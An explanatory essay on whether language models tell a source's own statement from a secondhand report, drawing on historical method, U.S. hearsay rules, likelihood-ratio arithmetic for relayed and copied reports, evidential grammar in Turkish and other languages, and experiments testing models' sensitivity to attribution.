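# Do language models distinguish a source's own statement from a secondhand report?

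## What separates a source's statement from a report of it?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. People use language models to answer questions, summarise documents and do research on the web. Many of the claims a model reads are secondhand. For example, a laboratory measures something, its university publicises the result, a newspaper writes it up and other sites copy the newspaper. Historians and courts have long distinguished what a source said from what other people say it said, because the two can differ and need different checks. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether language models also make this distinction.

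Take an invented case. An engineer inspects a road bridge and finds a crack in the main girder. Four texts then carry her finding:

- Her own inspection note: "I measured the crack this morning. It is 11 millimetres wide."
- A journalist's article: "The engineer said the crack was 11 millimetres wide."
- A blog post: "According to reports, the bridge has an 11-millimetre crack."
- An encyclopedia entry: "The bridge has an 11-millimetre crack in its main girder."

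All four texts give the same number, but they differ in how much they help a reader who doubts it. With the inspection note, the reader can ask the engineer which gauge she used and where she placed it. The newspaper article gives the reader someone to call. The blog shows that the blogger probably did not see the crack, but not whose reports he had read. The encyclopedia sentence gives the reader nothing to follow up, though it looks as reliable as the sentence beside it about the length of the bridge.

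The journalist's sentence can also be wrong in two ways: it can misstate what the engineer said or how wide the crack is. Her note can be wrong only about the width. If she said 11 millimetres because her gauge had slipped, and the crack is really 14, the journalist has quoted her accurately but misinformed his readers about the bridge. If she correctly said 17 and he misheard it as 11, the error is his. If she misread the gauge as 17, he misheard that as 11, and the crack is in fact 11 millimetres wide, his sentence is right about the bridge but wrong about what she said. The quotation and the measurement therefore have to be checked separately.

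*Primary testimony* is a statement by the person or body that observed, measured or decided the matter, in their own words. A ministry announcing a new speed limit gives primary testimony because it is the authority on what it decided, even though it has observed nothing. A *secondhand report* is a statement by someone else about what a source said or found, like the journalist's. The *attribution* is the part of the sentence that says whose claim it is, here "the engineer said". "According to reports" is also an attribution, though it barely identifies the source, and some languages use a verb ending to mark a claim as reported. The encyclopedia sentence is a *bare repetition*, a claim restated with no sign of who first made it. A *relay* is any person, page or program that passes a claim on without adding an observation of its own, and *provenance* is the path the claim travelled. If the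 encyclopedia's editor copied the blog and the blogger copied the newspaper, the provenance runs from engineer to journalist to blogger to editor, and everyone after the engineer is a relay.

Primary testimony can still be false, since an engineer can misread a gauge or lie. Calling it primary means only that it comes directly from the person who made the observation.

### Whole documents and single claims

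The best-known version of this distinction is the one historians make between primary and secondary sources. Consider the Source New York, a teaching site on historical documents, illustrates it with the Battle of Gettysburg. Accounts by people who were there are primary sources, and so are the generals' maps, photographs of the soldiers and articles by reporters in the field. A textbook or a historian's later book is secondary. Primary sources include more than testimony, since a photograph is a primary source but nobody's statement. The historian's distinction also applies most naturally to whole documents, and even those can be hard to classify. The site gives the example of a letter that a soldier's wife wrote during the war. Unless she saw the fighting, the letter is not a primary source for the battle, though it would presumably be an excellent one for what families at home had heard.

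Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), a classic manual of historical method, took the point much further. They argued that in nearly every document, most of the statements do not come from the author at first hand. Their example is a general describing a battle he commanded. Even he relates mostly what his officers told him, so his narrative is largely secondhand. In the terms used here, a single sentence of his might combine primary testimony about the order he issued at dawn with a secondhand report of the left flank's collapse. Each claim therefore needs its own label, whatever the page's general reputation.

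Several common kinds of text look awkward until one asks which claim is at issue.

A press release often quotes the director of the organisation that issued it. Suppose a hospital's release reads, "'We will close the ward in June,' said the director." A press officer may well have drafted the words, but the director approved them and the hospital made the decision, so the release is primary testimony about the closure. If the director adds, "An outside laboratory found no contamination," the release is a secondhand report of the laboratory's finding, from a party with an interest in the result, even though both statements are direct quotations from the same speaker.

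Translated quotations are harder to classify. If the engineer spoke Portuguese and an English newspaper prints her statement in quotation marks, the translator chose all the words inside them. It seems best to count a translated quotation as a secondhand report, though usually a good one. Errors are most likely in small words such as "may" and "about", which show how confident she was.

A review article that summarises twenty medical trials is a secondhand source for each trial's result, because the reviewers did not run the trials. If they also combined the twenty results into a single average, the review is the original source for that average. Someone who cites the review for one trial's result, rather than for the average, has therefore not gone to the source.

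A witness may also repeat what a colleague saw. "Daniel told me the crack had grown" is primary testimony about what Daniel said and a secondhand report about the crack. The drafters' note to Rule 602 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, in a copy from Justia, likewise distinguishes knowing that someone made a statement from knowing its subject matter. A witness who heard the statement knows it was made, but the rule still prevents her from testifying to its subject matter.

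### Hearsay in court

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what evidence U.S. federal courts may hear. Rule 801, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 802, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (2023), makes hearsay inadmissible unless a federal statute, the Rules of Evidence themselves or another rule of the Supreme Court allows it. The Rules of Evidence contain a long list of exceptions.

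The advisory committee that drafted the rules explained the distrust in notes that the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints with them. A witness can make mistakes in perceiving an event, remembering it or narrating it. Some writers add insincerity, but the committee thought it was only an aspect of the other three. The Anglo-American tradition guards against these dangers by having witnesses testify under oath, in person before the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination by the other side. The committee emphasized cross-examination most.

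If the journalist testifies, a lawyer can press him on whether he heard "eleven" or "seventeen", but not on how the engineer held the gauge when she measured the crack. All three safeguards therefore help test whether she gave the number he reported, but not whether that number was right.

The committee wrote that some evidence given without the safeguards may be better than much given with them, and that a blanket refusal of hearsay would be folly when the choice is between imperfect evidence and none. It also acknowledged the complaint that the traditional scheme, a general ban with many exceptions, is bulky and poor at separating good hearsay from bad. It kept the scheme anyway, partly because letting judges weigh each item would have made rulings hard to predict.

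A recent change to Rule 801 shows how much it matters whether a lawyer can question the speaker. Under the old rule, a witness's earlier statement that contradicted her testimony could serve as proof of its content only if she had made it in a formal setting, such as an earlier trial or a deposition, where she could be prosecuted for perjury if she lied. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) dropped that requirement in an April 2026 order, effective December 1, 2026. The reason, according to the committee note that the Court sent to Congress with the amendment, is that the dangers of hearsay are "largely nonexistent" because the speaker is now in the courtroom, where a lawyer can cross-examine her about the earlier statement.

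So the legal definition of hearsay does not exactly match the distinction between primary testimony and secondhand report. If a party gives the court the engineer's signed inspection note to prove the width of the crack, and she never testifies, the note is hearsay, though the court may well admit it under an exception. It is still primary testimony in the sense used here, which depends on who made the observation, because she measured the crack and wrote the note herself. The legal test is whether anyone can question the speaker. By that test, practically everything a language model reads would be hearsay, since a model cannot cross-examine the author of a web page.

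The law is most useful on the second half of its definition, the purpose for which someone offers a statement. The committee illustrates this with a lawsuit between a car dealer, Emich Motors, and General Motors. Emich contended that General Motors had revoked its franchise because Emich refused to finance sales through an affiliated finance company. Letters of complaint from customers were offered as another reason for the cancellation. The letters were relevant because customers had written them, whether or not the complaints were justified, so they were not hearsay.

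The same distinction applies to the bridge. Suppose the girder fails and a court must decide whether the city had been warned. A clerk testifies that the engineer told the mayor, "The crack is 11 millimetres wide." That testimony is admissible to prove that she warned the mayor, even if the crack was really 9 millimetres wide, but it is hearsay if offered to prove the width. Rule 805, which Indiana University prints beside the other two, covers hearsay within hearsay. When one statement contains another, each needs its own exception. How much each added layer weakens a claim is a question of evidential strength rather than admissibility, and is calculated separately.

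Historians cannot exclude a witness, so they try to trace a secondhand statement to its origin. Langlois and Seignobos wrote that the author of a document containing such a statement is "a mere agent of transmission", and that the critic must look for the author's informant, then the informant's informant, until he reaches the person who first made the claim. Old collections of Arab traditions make this possible because they list the successive people who vouched for each report. Usually the critic cannot trace the statement that far, and it stays anonymous. The historian James Harvey Robinson, in a guide to sources on Fordham University's site, gave an example of what may follow. The tale that Europe panicked as the year 1000 approached passed as fact for some three hundred years, and distinguished writers accepted and embroidered it, until a French scholar pointed out that it had no adequate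 basis. An editor's note from 1998 adds that some historians now make the much weaker claim that the year had some cultural importance.

### What it would mean for a model to keep track

To say that a model "tracks" where a claim came from can mean three different things, and each has its own test.

*Identification* is saying where a claim came from. Show the model the journalist's article and ask who measured the crack.

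*Preservation* means keeping that information in one's own text. One test is to ask a model for a one-sentence summary of the article and check whether the summary still includes "the engineer said".

*Use* means letting a claim's origin change how strongly one asserts it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tests this by giving a model the same claim once as plain fact and once as something somebody said, then comparing how far the model's stated probability moves in each case.

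A model could pass any one of these and fail the others. It might name the engineer when asked but leave her out of the summary. Or it might copy "the engineer said" into the summary and then, when someone asks whether the bridge is safe, answer as confidently as if it had measured the crack itself. People do this too. Langlois and Seignobos insisted that a doubtful fact comes to the historian with an estimate of its probability attached, "a label which he has no right to remove", presumably because some historians did remove it.

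Identification is the simplest of the three to test, but even it depends on a careful definition. *LaunderBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI research agents, asks models to classify how each person in a chain came to know something. Someone who witnessed the event has direct observation, someone who heard of it from a witness has testimony, and someone whose informant had not witnessed it has hearsay. (This "testimony" is narrower than the philosopher's, and what a person with testimony then passes on would count here as a secondhand report.) One version of the instructions made "testimony" depend on whether the person had a named teller. Under that wording, a blogger who heard about the crack from a named journalist has testimony even though the journalist never saw the bridge, and the difference between testimony and hearsay disappears from the second step of a chain onward. Models given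 this version appeared to make many mistakes. An audit by the model Claude Opus confirmed that the answer key was right, but the supposed mistakes matched the faulty definition exactly. The models had reported the named teller, as instructed, so their low scores reflected the wording of the test rather than a failure to tell testimony from hearsay.

It also matters whether a claim appeared in the model's training text or in its prompt. The training text is the large collection of pages from which the model learned. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps so that it predicts those pages better. After training, the model retains only the numbers, so it cannot check the pages to see whether a sentence began with "according to". The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model when asking for an answer, such as a question, an attached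 document or a page of search results. If that text includes an attribution, the model has the exact wording available as it writes.

A prompt can itself be a secondhand report of what a source said. In the main experiment of *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt states that a certain source gave a certain answer. The paper acknowledges that this is closer to a user passing on hearsay than to a system retrieving a document, so it also tests two other wordings on GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, both OpenAI models. One states that the model has searched the web and verified that the source gives this answer. The other presents the source and its answer as a search result. Only the account of how the source's answer reached the model changes between wordings.

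## How much should a secondhand report count?

Statisticians measure how strongly a report supports a claim by its *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability that the report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. A report that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and gives no evidence for or against the claim. A reader multiplies her *prior* odds, those she gave the claim before seeing the report, by this ratio to get the *posterior* odds she should accept afterwards.

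Suppose the engineer is again inspecting the cracked bridge, this time to determine whether the crack is wider than 10 millimetres, and that she answers correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is right. She then reports a wide crack with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't, so her report of a wide crack has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A reader who starts at even odds moves to 9 to 1, or 90%. A reader who starts at 10%, because few bridges of this kind have wide cracks, moves only to 50%.

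### A chain of relays

The journalist now passes her answer on and, through mishearing or carelessness, reverses it 10% of the time. His article is right when neither of them erred (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and also when both did, because two reversals of a yes-or-no answer cancel (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). That makes 0.82. A blogger who relays the article just as carelessly is right with probability 0.756. Write rₙ for the reliability of the nth report in the chain, counting the engineer's as the first. Each new relay gives

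rₙ₊₁ = 0.9rₙ + 0.1(1 − rₙ) = 0.1 + 0.8rₙ

so the distance between the reliability and one half shrinks by a fifth at every step, and

rₙ = 1/2 + (1/2)(0.8)ⁿ.

| Report | Reliability | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from 50% | Posterior from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's | 0.900 | 9.0 | 90% | 50% |
| The journalist's | 0.820 | 4.6 | 82% | 34% |
| The blogger's | 0.756 | 3.1 | 76% | 26% |

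The first relay alone cuts the likelihood ratio by about half. The twentieth report in such a chain is right 51% of the time, so a reader should barely update on it.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a more pessimistic figure. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he imagined twenty witnesses passing on an account of an incident from one to the next, each reliable with probability 9/10. Multiplying the twenty probabilities gave him less than a 1/8 chance that nobody in the chain erred. As an estimate of how often the last report is right, this is too low for a yes-or-no claim, because errors can cancel, but about right for a claim with many possible values. If the width of the crack could be any of a hundred equally likely figures, and anyone who errs picks one of the others at random, the twentieth report is right about 13% of the time, compared with 1% for a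 guess.

In practice, relays seldom err equally in both directions. A journalist who wants a story might turn "no wide crack" into "wide crack" 10% of the time and never do the reverse. His alarming reports then have a ratio of 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. His reassuring reports are as strong as the engineer's own, because he prints "no wide crack" only when she said so. The tenth exact reprint of her note is also as reliable as the first. On the web, where copying is easy, a greater danger than distortion is probably that readers count each reprint as separate evidence.

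### Copies and independent witnesses

Suppose a second engineer, also right 90% of the time, inspects the bridge and also reports a wide crack. If the two are independent, they would both be right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01. Their agreement therefore has a ratio of 81, which raises even odds to a probability of 98.8%. Independent here means that, whatever the crack's true width, an error by one engineer doesn't make an error by the other more likely. The two will still usually agree, because they are looking at the same crack.

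Suppose instead that five websites copy the first engineer's report word for word. Given the first copy, the other four would appear whether or not she was right, so each of those four has a ratio of 1. The five together have a ratio of 9 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 9. A reader who mistook them for five separate inspections would multiply five nines and get 59,049.

From even odds, that mistake raises the reader's estimate from 90% to 99.998%. It does more damage when the claim was improbable to begin with. Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, posed the problem of a witness who announces that someone has drawn a white ball from an urn in which all the other balls are black. If there are a hundred balls and the witness is right 90% of the time, the probability that the ball was white is only about 8% after his announcement. Five copies of the announcement leave it at 8%, but someone who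 counts them as five independent witnesses arrives at 99.8%. Two independent witnesses would bring it to 45%, and three to 88%.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs that a whole community shares. Agreement among everyone around you is a good reason to believe something only if they came to believe it independently, and often they heard it from one another. Even if each person who passed the claim on first judged its source trustworthy, those judgements count for something only if people formed them separately, and reputations spread by word of mouth too. Some claims circulate with no identifiable source, and people accept them because other people do, which is circular.

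### Reports that partly share a source

Most sets of reports fall between these extremes. Two engineers may own the same make of gauge, or two reporters may have attended the same briefing. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case there are k numerical estimates whose errors follow bell curves of the same width, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The k estimates are then worth

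k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, variance being the usual measure of how widely errors spread. If one estimate has variance v, the average of k independent estimates has variance v/k. When the errors are correlated, each overlaps with the k − 1 others and the variance of the average rises to v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The formula gives the number of independent estimates that would have the same variance.

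Five estimates with ρ = 0 are worth five independent estimates. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth 1.67, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. Adding more correlated estimates does not help much. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred are worth 1.98, and the total never reaches 2 however many are added. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the value of one more correlated expert under this formula as "usually very little".

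*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) works through a case that makes ρ easier to understand, in which several people read one document. Each reader's figure contains the document's error and the reader's own, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the document. If the engineer's written figure is typically off by 1 millimetre, and each clerk typically adds another 1 millimetre of error in reading her handwriting, half the variance is shared and ρ is 0.5. One clerk's figure has a variance of 2, the average of two clerks' figures has a variance of 1.5, and the average of ten has a variance of 1.1. Adding more clerks brings the variance closer to 1 but never below it, because every clerk's figure includes the engineer's error.

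The formula is exact only for numerical estimates of this kind. For yes-or-no reports, calculating directly is safer. If there is an even chance that the second engineer never went to the bridge and copied the first, the two reports agree on the right answer with probability 0.855 (halfway between 0.9 and 0.81) and on the wrong one with probability 0.055 (halfway between 0.1 and 0.01). The ratio of these probabilities is 15.5, far closer to the 9 for a copy than to the 81 for an independent inspection. Even a moderate suspicion of copying should therefore remove most of a second report's value.

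### Can the reports reveal who copied whom?

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara extends the term to reports that look like additional evidence but add no information beyond the reports already in hand. Bara also proves that a reader cannot always detect them from the reports alone.

The theorem concerns two reports that both answer yes, each with a known reliability p, and a reader who starts at even odds. If the second report is an exact copy of the first, the correct posterior is p. If it is independent, the correct posterior is p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]. For p = 0.7, these are 0.700 and 0.845. A rule that uses only the content of the reports has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer and be wrong in at least one. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 0.77, which is off by about 0.072 in each case. Choosing the answer at random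 does not help, because the expected error is still at least that large in one of the two cases.

This result means that software cannot reliably correct for copying by comparing the texts and discarding near-duplicates. Two honest witnesses can write almost the same sentence, and a single source can be summarised or translated until it looks like several. Similar wording may still be useful evidence of copying, and a reader who estimates the chance of copying, as in the even-chance example, can do well on average. But that reader will be overconfident when the reports are copies and underconfident when they are not.

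Bara also ran experiments with a small language model. The model read invented memos about a fictional company and estimated its quarterly revenue from the memos' figures, which differed somewhat from the true revenue. A formula then combined the estimates into a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the formula treated every estimate as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. With 16 readings of 16 different memos, the range from the same formula contained the true revenue 93% of the time. Rereading one memo improved the estimate very little because the model tended to repeat its mistakes (errors in separate readings had a correlation of about 0.72).

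In another experiment, Bara replaced the model's explanations with stock text, alike in some trials and varied in others, and had software group the reports by how similar the explanations were. Varying the text raised the average number of groups by 1.4. The software was supposed to detect the number of underlying memos, but raising that number from one to four raised the average by 0.04. Bara designed the test to vary wording independently of origin, so it does not show how often such software fails on ordinary text.

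A complete record of who copied whom would help a great deal, but it would not prove that reports are independent. Bara points out that apparently separate documents can depend on an unrecorded source, and that the same disturbance in their surroundings can affect separate instruments.

### Locke's rule and the disappearance of history

The English philosopher John Locke had worked out much of this without numbers by the end of the seventeenth century. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he began from a rule of English law that an attested copy of a record was good proof but a copy of a copy was not. He extended the rule to testimony in general, writing that "each remove weakens the force of the proof". He complained that some people reasoned the opposite way, treating as certain what a sensible contemporary of the first witness would have doubted, only because others had since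 repeated it. He also held that "no probability can rise higher than its first original".

Relays made only from some piece of evidence cannot together contain more information about the world than the evidence did. Bara derives this ceiling from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Locke was thinking of people who cite a witness "one after another", each relying on the last. Testimony does weaken along such a chain, provided that the relays make mistakes.

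The outcome is different when every journalist speaks to the witness. Suppose five journalists each interview the engineer, independently reverse her answer 10% of the time, and all report a wide crack. One article has a ratio of 4.6. The five together have a ratio of 8.999, because it is now almost certain what she said. Combining them restores nearly all the evidence lost to careless reporting, but the result cannot exceed the ratio of 9 for her own statement. Editors of ancient texts similarly compare surviving manuscripts to recover the original wording.

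According to a review by Caraway (1994), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady counted Locke's view among the paradoxes of testimony in his book *Testimony* (1992), because if every transmission makes a message less reliable, history must eventually disappear. Locke plainly did not expect that. He gave the existence of Julius Caesar as an example of something nobody can help believing, and he insisted that he did not mean to make history less credible.

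Coady's general account of testimony suggests how a report can stay credible after many retellings. He thought that much of the support for our trust in what people tell us comes from how our different sources of information fit together. The evidence that Caesar existed comes from several ancient authors and many lines of copying, along with coins and inscriptions that nobody had to retell. A single chain of fallible relays does decay towards worthlessness, as Locke's rule implies, but parallel chains can recover what the copyists lost, and separate original witnesses can together justify more confidence than any one of them could alone.

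### Where the 90% comes from

Coady was also arguing against the more radical idea that secondhand knowledge is not knowledge at all. In *How do I know?*, another review of the book, Burnyeat traces this idea to Plato, who held that a jury that reaches the right verdict by listening to eyewitnesses has a true opinion but does not know who committed the crime. Locke held a similar view about philosophy and the sciences, writing that we may as well hope to see with other people's eyes as to know by their understandings.

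David Hume was more generous, holding that we are entitled to believe testimony because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. Coady replied, in Caraway's account, that this argument is circular if it rests on the experience of humanity as a whole, presumably because each of us knows about most of that experience only from other people. If it rests on what each person has checked personally, it fails because nobody has checked nearly enough. Coady concluded that testimony is as basic a source of knowledge as perception, memory and inference, and that all four depend on one another. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* gives the example of a scientist who relies on the labels on her chemicals even in her own experiments.

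Hume and Coady disagree about one of the inputs to this arithmetic, so the arithmetic can't settle their dispute. Someone has to supply the 90% figure for the engineer, and a reader who looks up her record is relying on other people's reports about her, which vary in reliability too. Coady seems to be right that no one can build all these numbers from personal observation. But a weaker version of Hume's point still holds, because a reader who has some numbers to start from can revise them when reports turn out true or false.

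### Can a report be better than its source?

On one view of testimony, a speaker who knows something transmits that knowledge to the hearer. *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, a philosophy thesis, defends a version in which the speaker's justification for what she says also supports the belief the hearer forms from her testimony. It argues against the view that the hearer infers that the claim is true from the fact that the speaker made it, and against the view that the hearer's belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. The likelihood ratio fits these two rival views more naturally, because it depends only on how well statements match facts and not on what the speaker knows.

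The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave counterexamples to the claim that a hearer can learn from a speaker only what the speaker knows. In one, a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution accurately because she considers it her duty. She does not believe that humans evolved from an earlier species, so she does not know it, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her. The likelihood ratio stays high despite her disbelief, as long as she follows a good textbook. A defender of transmission can answer that the biologists knew, and that their knowledge reached the pupils through her. That answer seems fair, but it gives up the requirement that everyone in the chain know.

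Another of Lackey's cases is harder to answer in this way. A woman consistently misperceives animals and just as consistently lies about what she thinks she saw, so what she tells people is reliably true. Nobody earlier in the chain has the knowledge that her hearers would need to get from her. The chain calculation still covers this case easily, since her two errors are reversals that cancel when both error rates are 100%. But a likelihood ratio cannot settle whether her hearers, who are lucky that her reports are true, *know* what she tells them.

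In both cases the hearer ends up better informed than the speaker. More commonly, a later report improves on an earlier one because someone checked. Suppose an editor receives the engineer's report, sends a second engineer who is right 95% of the time and independent of the first, and publishes only if the second confirms the crack. The article would appear with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 if the crack is wide and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 if it is not. The article's ratio is 171, compared with 9 for the first engineer's report. Locke's ceiling still holds, because the article now rests on two original reports. If the editor only phones the first engineer to confirm the quotation, the call can raise a careless reporter's ratio from 4.6 towards 9, but no higher.

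A secondhand report is weaker evidence than its source when the reporter only relays it, but it can be much stronger when the reporter has looked into the matter. The two kinds of report can be worded identically, so it helps to know what the reporter did. A language model can produce either kind. Bara notes that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct it using what it learned in training, so the paraphrase can contain information that the report lacked. Whether the correction is new evidence depends on where the information in the training text came from. If that text was an earlier copy of the engineer's own note, the correction only repeats what she reported.

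## Do models respond to the words that mark a claim as hearsay?

An English speaker can pass on hearsay without marking it as hearsay. She can say "The dog bit the man" whether she watched the attack or heard about it from a neighbour. According to the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald's book *Evidentiality* (2004), speakers of Tariana, an Arawak language of the Amazon, must add a grammatical marker that shows whether they saw the event, heard it happen, assumed it or learned of it from someone else.

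Linguists call such a marker an *evidential*. Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, has four of them, which attach to the end of the verb:

| Form of "burned" | Translation | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| pʰa·bék-a | "burned" | Direct knowledge, probably by sight |
| pʰa·békʰ-ink'e | "burned" | Felt the sensation |
| pʰa·bék-ine | "must have burned" | Saw circumstantial evidence |
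| pʰa·békʰ-·le | "burned, they say" | Heard it from someone |

About a quarter of the world's languages have some grammar of this kind, and many of these systems are simpler. Aikhenvald (2015) lists some that separate only reported information from everything else, and observes that each marker tends to cover more meanings in systems with few markers.

English has "they say", "I hear that" and "alleged", but Aikhenvald doesn't count these as true evidentials, because speakers can leave them out and they don't form a grammatical system. French comes a little closer, because it can mark a claim as hearsay by putting the verb in the conditional. In a newspaper, "il a reconnu sa culpabilité" means that a man has admitted his guilt, while "il aurait reconnu sa culpabilité" means that he has reportedly admitted it.

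A reader of English can therefore infer very little from the absence of a hearsay marker. In Tariana, the editor would have to add the marker for reported information to the encyclopedia's sentence about the crack in the bridge, though he still would not have to name the engineer.

### Source or commitment?

Linguists disagree about what evidentials mean. Some hold that their core meaning is the source of the information, and that listeners add any hint of doubt. Others treat them as a branch of epistemic modality, the part of grammar that expresses how certain a speaker is. In some languages, a hearsay marker suggests that the speaker won't vouch for the claim, and in others it doesn't. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, follow the linguist Kasper Boye in separating *evidence*, which can be direct or indirect,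 from *commitment*, a scale of confidence that runs from full support through partial support to neutral.

How much a reader should discount a report depends on whether "they say" only marks the claim as secondhand or also expresses doubt. Any secondhand claim may have picked up errors as it was repeated. If the speaker also expresses doubt, the reader has a second reason for caution, because the speaker may know something about whoever told them that the reader doesn't.

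Turkish is a much-studied case. It has two past-tense suffixes, which linguists write as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for the sounds that change to match the rest of the word. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, give this pair of sentences, in which the ending on "Ali'yi" marks Ali as the person seen:

- *Ahmet Ali'yi gör-dü* (Ahmet, Ali, see + *-DI*): "Ahmet saw Ali", from a speaker who witnessed it.
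- *Ahmet Ali'yi gör-müş* (Ahmet, Ali, see + *-mIş*): "Ahmet apparently saw Ali" or "Ahmet reportedly saw Ali".

The suffix *-mIş* covers both hearsay and inference. Linguists disagree about whether *-DI* means "I witnessed this". Some think it is an ordinary past tense, and that listeners infer direct knowledge from the context in which people typically use it.

Karakaş and Şimşek approached the question through commitment, using a theory from the linguists Anastasia Giannakidou and Alda Mari that represents what a speaker knows as a set M of ways the world might be. The speaker is fully committed to a claim p if p is true in every world in M, and less than fully committed if p is true in at least one world in M and false in at least one other. Hearing p from a source she trusts completely could remove the worlds where p is false, even though she saw nothing herself. If *-DI* expresses commitment,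 she should then be more willing to use it.

To test this, the researchers wrote sentences with the last word missing and asked 75 native speakers living in Turkey to finish them. Some began with a source that people generally trust, as in "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...". Others began with a doubtful one, such as "the lady next door". A separate group had rated the sources, and the researchers revised or dropped any sentence whose source did not get the intended rating.

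The speakers completed 3,000 of these sentences, half with a trusted source and half with a distrusted one. They used *-DI* in 48.5% of the trusted-source sentences and 36.5% of the distrusted-source sentences. They used *-mIş* in 23.1% and 33.9%, respectively. The remaining completions, a little under 30% in both cases, used neither suffix. In a comparison that matched sentences by content, the odds of *-DI* over *-mIş* were about twice as high after a trusted source.

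All the claims in these sentences are hearsay, because each one begins with "according to". If the suffixes marked only the type of source, trust should have made no difference. The result therefore supports the view that Turkish speakers also use them to express commitment. The opening words may have encouraged this, since a speaker who has already said "according to the lady next door" does not need a suffix to show that she is relaying something. No sentence described an event that the speaker had witnessed, so the experiment did not test the more basic contrast between seeing and being told.

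### How models choose between the suffixes

Karakaş and Şimşek then gave ten language models 200 sentences of the same sort, 100 with trusted sources and 100 with distrusted ones, and asked for each completion three times. In one prompt they asked for the missing word, and in a second they asked for a word in the past tense. In the third they gave the *-DI* and *-mIş* forms of a verb and asked which fitted better.

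The table shows how many percentage points more often *-DI* appeared after a trusted source than after a distrusted one, counting only answers with one of the two suffixes. A negative figure means the model used *-DI* more often after a distrusted source.

| | Missing word | Past-tense word | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers | +15.8 | | |
| Gemma-3-27B | +9.6 | +13.4 | +12.6 |
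| Gemma-2-9B, Turkish version | +6.9 | +2.2 | +16.0 |
| Orbita-v0.1 | −14.0 | +18.1 | +7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Turkish version | −20.4 | −9.7 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.7 | −3.2 | +4.0 |

Only Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, behaved much the same way under all three prompts. Orbita and GPT-OSS-20B changed direction. The other five models mostly showed small shifts, always used the same suffix, or gave too few usable answers. With the first prompt, the share of answers containing either suffix ranged from 0% for one of the Turkish models to 64.5% for Gemma-3-27B.

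Several of these figures are less reliable than they appear. With the first prompt, the shifts in both Gemma models and the reversed shift in Orbita were statistically significant, but the researchers counted a model's three answers to the same sentence as separate observations. Those answers were probably near copies, because the models were set to answer with very little randomness. With the second prompt, the researchers counted each sentence once, and only Gemma-3-27B's shift was significant. With the third, eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction as humans, but no single shift remained significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

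Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the models do not reliably reproduce the human pattern. That seems right for most of the ten models, but one of their supporting arguments is weak. They score a forced choice as correct if the model picks *-DI* after a trusted source and *-mIş* after a distrusted one, and report that most models score between 50% and 58%, close to chance. The Turkish speakers' answers would score 58% (1,236 of 2,131) by the same measure. People only lean towards one suffix or the other, so a model that imitated them perfectly would also score close to chance.

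These models are also small or medium-sized, with between 10 million and 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. So the experiment gives little indication of how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

Li and colleagues tested how well models choose English words that express how certain something is, and larger models did much better. In their stories, a toy is hidden in one of three boxes. If the text rules out two boxes, the toy "must" be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right word 51% to 72% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for four models with 70 or 72 billion. Models of both sizes did better when the answer was "must", so they typically erred by sounding more certain than the story allowed. None of the stories involves hearsay, but a model that picks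 "must" when the evidence supports only "may" will probably also struggle to match its wording to a doubtful report.

### What "she said" implies

Understanding hearsay requires a different skill from producing it. A reader has to know which verbs imply that the claim after them is true. "The engineer discovered that the crack had grown" implies that the crack had grown, but "the engineer said that the crack had grown" does not. Linguists call verbs like "discovered" *veridical*.

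In practice people are less strict than this. *Hearsay or Fact?* recounts that in 2019 Ross and Pavlick tested 1,500 pairs of sentences covering 137 verbs, and found that both human readers and BERT, an early language model, tended to treat the verbs as veridical, meaning that they took the clause after the verb to be true. This habit is reasonable when most of what people report is true, but it means that a reader can believe what follows "she said" even though no one has vouched for it.

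False claims provide a simple way to test whether a model distinguishes a claim from someone's belief in it. Consider "Mary believes that London is the capital of France. Does Mary believe that London is the capital of France?" The answer is yes, regardless of which city is the capital. The answer is also yes for "I believe that London is the capital of France. Do I believe that London is the capital of France?"

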